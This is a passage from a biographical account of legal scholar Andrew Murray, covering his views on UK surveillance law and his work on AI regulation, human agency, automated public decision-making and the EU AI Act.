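Murray argued in a blog post that the part of the Act the government had changed was originally meant to let police investigators examine a computer they had seized. The government said that the Intelligence Services Act 1994 already permitted hacking and that the code only supplied detail. Murray replied that the drafters of the 1994 Act could have borrowed the word "access" from the Computer Misuse Act if they had meant to cover hacking. He also took the new provisions as a sign that the government doubted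 its existing powers. That point is weaker, because a tribunal had recently ruled on how much detail the law required, which gave the government another reason to spell those powers out.

The letter was neutral on surveillance itself, but Murray said in IT Pro's *Legal scholars plead with MPs over Snooper’s Charter* that there was "little evidence that mass surveillance is a proportionate response" to the risks Britain faced.

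The government published a draft Investigatory Powers Bill in November 2015. Murray thought it stated many existing powers more clearly, but he objected to two parts of it. One was a new power to make companies keep "internet connection records", which list the websites and apps that a device has used. The Home Office compared these records to itemised phone bills, but Murray considered them much more intrusive because they might reveal a person's religion or medical condition.

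He also objected to ministers' role in issuing warrants. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wanted ministers to keep that power because they could weigh the wider political context. Two other reviews, by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation and the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, recommended that judges decide in cases of serious crime. Under the bill, ministers would issue every warrant and judges would review it on fairly narrow grounds. Murray could see why a minister might decide in national security cases, but not why a politician should approve intercepting an organised criminal's calls.

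Murray and two LSE colleagues, Orla Lynskey and Bernard Keenan, also wrote four short briefings on the bill for parliamentarians. Murray and Keenan argued that the judges and the tribunal overseeing surveillance needed enough resources and independence to do their work properly. In his own briefing, Murray compared British powers with those in the United States and France. Keenan wrote about bulk data collection and Lynskey about data protection.

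Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016 and kept the provisions on connection records and ministerial warrants. A month later, in a case Murray had cited against the bill, the Court of Justice ruled that EU law barred states from requiring general and indiscriminate retention of communications data.

### Edited books and reviewing

Murray's interest in surveillance goes back at least to *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a book he edited with Mathias Klang that came out around the start of 2005. The book covers how digital technology helps people to exercise rights such as privacy and free expression, and how states use the same technology to suppress those rights. In his own chapter, Murray asked whether states should also have a right to informational privacy.

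*EU Regulation of E-Commerce*, which he edited with Arno Lodder of VU Amsterdam, is a more practical book, a legal commentary that explains legislation provision by provision. The first edition, in 2017, covered the E-Commerce Directive, consumer law, electronic identification and the General Data Protection Regulation, which had yet to take effect. The 2022 edition also covered copyright, digital content, electronic payments and competition law. Murray wrote its chapter on the EU's open internet rules, which limit how far internet providers may block or slow particular traffic. He had written about the subject with Lucie Audibert in 2016.

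He has also assessed research for German funding bodies, as a reviewer for the 2024 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, one of Germany's leading research awards, and for the Clusters of Excellence programme, which pays for large research projects at German universities.

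## From internet law to artificial intelligence

Murray turned to AI in his inaugural lecture at LSE on 30 September 2015. Its title quoted *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an astronaut asks the ship's computer, HAL 9000, to let him back in and it refuses. According to LSE's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2015), Murray expected sentient machines to arrive soon, and thought that within 50 to 100 years everything lawyers understood about law would "become incorrect".

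Murray distinguished assisted, supplementary and autonomous decision-making. Software makes autonomous decisions alone, but in the other two kinds, as he later explained, it shares the decision with a person. Most of his later work on AI is about shared decisions, in which a person still appears to be in charge.

The lecture introduced a forthcoming book, *The Objective Self: Identity and Law in the Digital Society*, about how legal ideas of personality and the self would have to change as AI developed. The book seems never to have come out. Neither his LSE profile, *Andrew Murray*, nor LSE's list of 49 works, *Murray, Andrew D*, includes it. *Almost Human* (2021) covers some of the same topics, so he may have used the material there.

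Meanwhile, he became interested in how smart devices affect their users. In LSE's *The merging of science fiction with fact* (2017), he said that people who hand decisions to Siri or Alexa let their brains get lazier. His example was Asiana Flight 214, which hit a seawall at San Francisco after its pilots, who had flown mostly on autopilot, reacted too slowly to a bad approach. He accepted that, because human error causes most air and road accidents, removing people from the process usually makes it safer. He also saw no reason why machines could not eventually learn empathy, intuition and creativity.

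In *When machines become sentient*, Murray (2018) described the harm to users as a loss of autonomy. People making decisions in 1987 had incomplete information, but a human being had chosen what to keep and discard. Thirty years later they had far more information, and algorithms did the choosing. Murray also argued that a sentient machine would have to count as an intelligent life form, and that using it as a tool would be no different from using a human being as one. He has since written less about machine rights and much more about filtering.

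### Two paths from invention to regulation

Black and Murray approached AI through the history of earlier inventions. An invention starts as an idea, then becomes a prototype and finally a commercial product. The state may require a licence before anyone can sell it. Otherwise, companies go straight to market, and regulation comes later, if at all.

Radio needed licences early because the spectrum has room for only so many stations. Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated it in 1896, governments held a conference on it in Berlin in 1906, and the US Congress took it up in 1910. The telephone was twenty years older, but companies could add more copper wire as long as someone paid for it. After Alexander Graham Bell's monopoly ended in 1894, thousands of competitors began connecting customers, and average daily calls per 1,000 Americans rose from 37 in 1895 to 391 in 1910. Congress did not regulate the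 telephone until 1910, in an Act that Black and Murray blame for AT&T's later monopoly.

Since the 1980s, governments have required prior approval mainly for safety reasons rather than because of scarcity, as with medicines and self-driving cars. They mostly left the internet to the market and passed separate laws on problems such as copyright infringement and hate speech. A few platforms then came to govern much of life online through their contracts with users. Black and Murray think governments concentrated on individual harms and failed to see that a network that so many people depend on creates risks for the whole system.

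They feared the same would happen with AI. In 2019 they thought the AI debate was roughly where the internet debate had been in 1991 or 1992. They expected some people to argue, as the cyber-libertarians had, that no government had the authority to regulate AI, and others to answer with rules against particular harms, while a few corporations took control. If governments failed to act for another five to ten years, they wrote, the public would be at the mercy of those companies in twenty years.

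The comparison is weak on scarcity. Black and Murray thought AI had no scarcity problem because data seemed limitless, but large AI models also need advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which are in short supply. By their own account of radio, such scarcity can give a government reason to intervene early.

### Ethics codes and types of risk

In 2019 governments were responding to concerns about AI mainly with codes of ethics. Black and Murray noted that the EU's expert group on AI had seven philosophers or ethicists and four lawyers. The group said that AI should be lawful, but meant only that AI should comply with existing law.

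They objected to relying on such codes for several reasons. A company's legal duties to its business will usually override its voluntary promises. Medicine and similar professions can enforce ethical standards because they have long-standing norms, ways of putting them into practice and a body that can withdraw a licence, but AI developers had none of these. Computer scientists and philosophers had also held much the same debate about computer ethics in the 1980s and 1990s, and it faded once the internet became too valuable for voluntary standards to control.

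Black and Murray accept that regulation needs ethics, but only as one part of a larger system. A regulator also has to understand how people behave, which organisations are involved, how the technology works and which tools will change behaviour. The public has to trust the regulator too. They suggest choosing the tools by asking whether a harm falls on individuals or on a whole system, and whether compensation could put it right.

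| | Compensation can repair the harm | Compensation cannot repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals bear the risk | Claims after the event, as with faulty products; sometimes authorisation first, as in financial services | Licensing, continuing checks and a higher standard of consent, as with medicines |
| The risk is systemic | Rules in advance as well as remedies, as with payment systems | Tight control of development as well as use, as with nuclear power |

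They put the internet with payment systems, so on this view it should have had rules in advance.

They then applied the scheme to AI, using work by Chris Reed, Murray's co-author on the legitimacy of internet law. A decision tree is a program that works through a fixed series of questions, so its developer can set out its reasoning before anyone uses it. A neural network learns its own patterns from data, so nobody can set out its reasoning in advance, although testers can check how reliable its results are. Reed would accept such testing, or even no transparency, where compensation can repair the harm to an individual, as after a car accident. He would allow an AI system that threatens human rights and has no clear benefit to society only if its developer could explain its reasoning beforehand.

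Black and Murray wanted existing regulators, such as those for medical devices, to write rules for AI in their own fields. They suggested annual transparency reports from AI developers as a first step, but did not design a complete regime.

### *Almost Human*

Murray set out his main argument about AI in the Asser Lecture, which he gave on 26 November 2020 for the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. The book version is called *Almost Human: Law and Human Agency in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*.

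He begins with the idea that law is a product of human agency, people's capacity to act and choose for themselves. A community turns its experience into law through argument, legislation and court decisions. If software increasingly determines what the community's members see, it affects the law they make. It may also weaken the rule of law, the principle that those in power must act under public rules that people can understand and challenge.

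Murray took his test of free choice from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. To be autonomous, a person needs the capacity to choose, options to choose from, and freedom from interference in choosing. Murray thinks algorithms mainly threaten the last of these. In *The Time has Come for International Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, he told van den Meerssche, a researcher at the institute, about four ways they do this.

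Murray calls the effects on a customer's own options "internal" and the effects on how a bank judges the customer "external". Suppose a customer looks for a loan on an app. The app removes some loans from consideration and offers a short list of others, chosen according to priorities that the customer cannot see. When the customer applies, the bank's software builds a profile from the data it has gathered. It may miss something important, such as a new job, because nobody programmed it to look for that or gave it access to the information.

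Part of the problem is datafication, a term Murray takes from earlier writers for reducing the world's complexity to data values. The bank's software works with a set of numbers, which leaves out much of what a person might have explained to a bank manager.

Murray used populism as an example of the effect on law. Social media services promote stories that their users are likely to enjoy, so a campaigner with a little money can plant a false story and let the software spread it. Voters who believe it may then change who sits in the legislature. This is plausible, but the example does not show how often this decides elections, and partisan newspapers have long had a similar influence.

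He was also sceptical of the usual safeguard of keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine proposes. American forces had tracked mobile phones to identify targets for drone strikes in Afghanistan. Murray asked whether a 23-year-old officer would refuse to fire when both the intelligence agencies and the drone had confirmed the target. He called the human in such a system "the biological switch that the machine is pressing". People do sometimes refuse, as Stanislav Petrov did when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, but they need good information and enough time to use it. Murray therefore wanted operators to know how the system had gathered and processed its data, and politicians to oversee military AI more closely.

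For AI in general, he called for binding national law, enforced by regulators, and an international AI office. He compared this office to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets standards for telecommunications. He thought that without common standards, the United States and China would each write rules to suit their own industries. He was uneasy about letting the EU set the standard through its market power, because he found something colonial in Europe telling African countries how to regulate.

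### Objections and replies

Van den Meerssche suggested to Murray that tools have always shaped human choices, so AI may not be a special case. Murray agreed about the past, but said that people can examine a radio or a broadcasting system and decide how far to rely on it. With machine learning, he said, they cannot tell how the software reaches its results. Even its programmers can no longer follow it after a few rounds of training, and he thought the data behind each decision kept changing as the system learned.

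This reply is only partly convincing. Many AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them, so a tester can run the same version repeatedly. Murray also called AI the first product to reach the market without anyone understanding it, but doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before scientists discovered how it worked. Regulators can approve a medicine because trials show what it does. Similar trials of the bank's software would help too, but a rejected customer would not learn from them what to challenge.

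Murray himself raised another objection, that algorithms may give people more choice than they would otherwise have because the world is so complex. He accepted that this may be objectively true, but said that people do not know what they are giving up in return. For example, the app may show the customer more loans than any high street without the customer knowing which ones it left out.

Van den Meerssche questioned Murray's preference for law over ethics, citing the American scholar Julie Cohen, who argues that law itself helped to build the economic power of technology companies. Murray agreed, and said that companies had turned law from the rules of the game into a tool for playing it. He wanted law to reflect a society's values again but thought he was probably in a minority. Until that changed, he said, a law for AI would probably be no better than an ethical framework. This was a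 large concession, because he had argued a year earlier that ethics could not substitute for law. A law does, however, give a regulator or court something to enforce.

In a reply published by the Asser Institute (2021), Taylor Woodcock thought Murray had missed a step, because lawyers should first work out how far existing international law already assumes that humans make the decisions. For example, if a commander's duties in war require an informed human choice, relying too heavily on software might already be illegal. Woodcock agreed with Murray that the debate paid too little attention to partly autonomous weapons.

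### Risk and human agency

Murray's lecture seems to contradict his article with Black. In the article, Murray and Black say that regulation should manage the risks of AI, but in the lecture Murray rejects risk-based regulation, which puts the heaviest duties on the uses of a technology that seem most dangerous.

The two positions are closer than they look. Black and Murray complained that governments overlook systemic harms while noticing individual ones. A gradual loss of human agency is a systemic harm that compensation could not repair, so their scheme would call for the strictest control. A regulator who only ranked separate uses of AI by danger could easily miss this harm, because no single news feed or list of loans looks very dangerous.

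But the scheme would then treat everyday recommendation software rather like nuclear power, which Murray has not asked for. He told van den Meerssche that he did not object to people giving up some of their autonomy to AI, as long as they knew what they were doing and the AI was properly regulated. Black and Murray had said that individual consent is not enough when a risk is systemic. One voter's informed decision to rely on a news feed does not protect other voters from the feed's effect on an election. Murray also wanted a political debate about how much choice to hand over, and a collective decision would address systemic risk better than individual consent.

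### Public decisions and the courts

Murray had predicted in the interview that the state, rather than business, would be responsible for most of the AI that harms individuals, in areas such as immigration, housing and disability benefits. *Automated public decision making and the need for regulation* (Murray, 2024) explains that the state differs from business because only the state can compel people to use its services and accept its decisions. Someone claiming a disability benefit, unlike a bank customer, cannot go to another provider. Murray therefore called for a policy on automated decisions in public services, with enough oversight to protect people from bias, error and secrecy.

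British law soon moved the other way. In *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, Summers (2025) warned that the government's data bill would weaken an existing limit on fully automated decisions, and Parliament passed the bill that June. Meanwhile, as the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) pointed out, chatbots were letting civil servants with no technical training use AI in their work.

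That November, in the Solicitors Journal article *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability*, Murray warned against confusing "enthusiasm with legitimacy, or automation with authority". People may dislike a legal decision, he argued, but the legal system should let them understand and challenge it. He cited SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, as a case where judges struggled to see what they were reviewing. The Dutch court nevertheless ruled against SyRI in 2020, partly because the system was opaque.

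In *Digital Legal Agents and Access to Justice*, a lecture to the City of London Solicitors' Company, Murray (2026) applied the argument to the courts. He acknowledged that many people badly need legal help. In 80% of private family cases in England and Wales, at least one side has no lawyer, and a survey by the consumer group Which? found that 22% of adults under 35 often or always use AI instead of seeking professional legal advice. He accepted that AI could summarise documents, predict outcomes and administer rules that work mechanically, but said it could not weigh and decide a case because it has data but no experience.

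He feared that wealthy companies would keep human judges while a tenant facing eviction would get a decision from an algorithm, with an official who had little reason to depart from it. This was still a forecast, as the court service AI pilots he listed were for transcribing, summarising and anonymising.

Murray has become firmer on this point. In 2017 he thought machines might learn empathy, and in 2020 he did not object in principle to using AI to clear court backlogs, although he found it "slightly dehumanizing". By 2026 he was saying that justice requires a decision-maker capable of empathy, wisdom and moral judgment.

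His main cautionary example was Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent out more than 400,000 wrongful demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. It shows how much damage automation can do when people cannot easily contest it. But it fits awkwardly with his division between mechanical work and judgment, since Robodebt was mechanical. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight. Anyone could have understood the calculation, but the government had no legal basis for using it and left claimants to prove the result wrong.

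### The AI Act, the UN and newer models

The EU chose the risk-based approach that Murray had rejected. Its AI Act bans a few practices, puts strict duties on high-risk uses and leaves most other software with few obligations. Software that assesses whether someone can repay a loan counts as high-risk, but most software that chooses what people see does not. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Most duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

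Murray proposed an international body, and in 2020 he wanted governments to start building it within two years. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has since supported the idea. In June 2023 he spoke in favour of an international AI agency, suggesting the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and in November 2026 he called for a global framework on AI.

AI has changed more than the law has. In 2020 Murray described machine learning as pattern recognition that estimates how likely something is to be "yes or no". Lord Sales noted that language models can now produce human-like text and reasoning in response to ordinary prompts. In his 2026 lecture, Murray listed consumer products that use AI for legal work. One of them, Garfield.AI, drafts the letter a claimant sends before suing and the document that sets out the claim.

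An AI model can also write reasons for a decision about someone's benefits, and an official could check those reasons against the law. But the reasons may leave out what actually shaped the decision, so the official may still not know how the model reached it.
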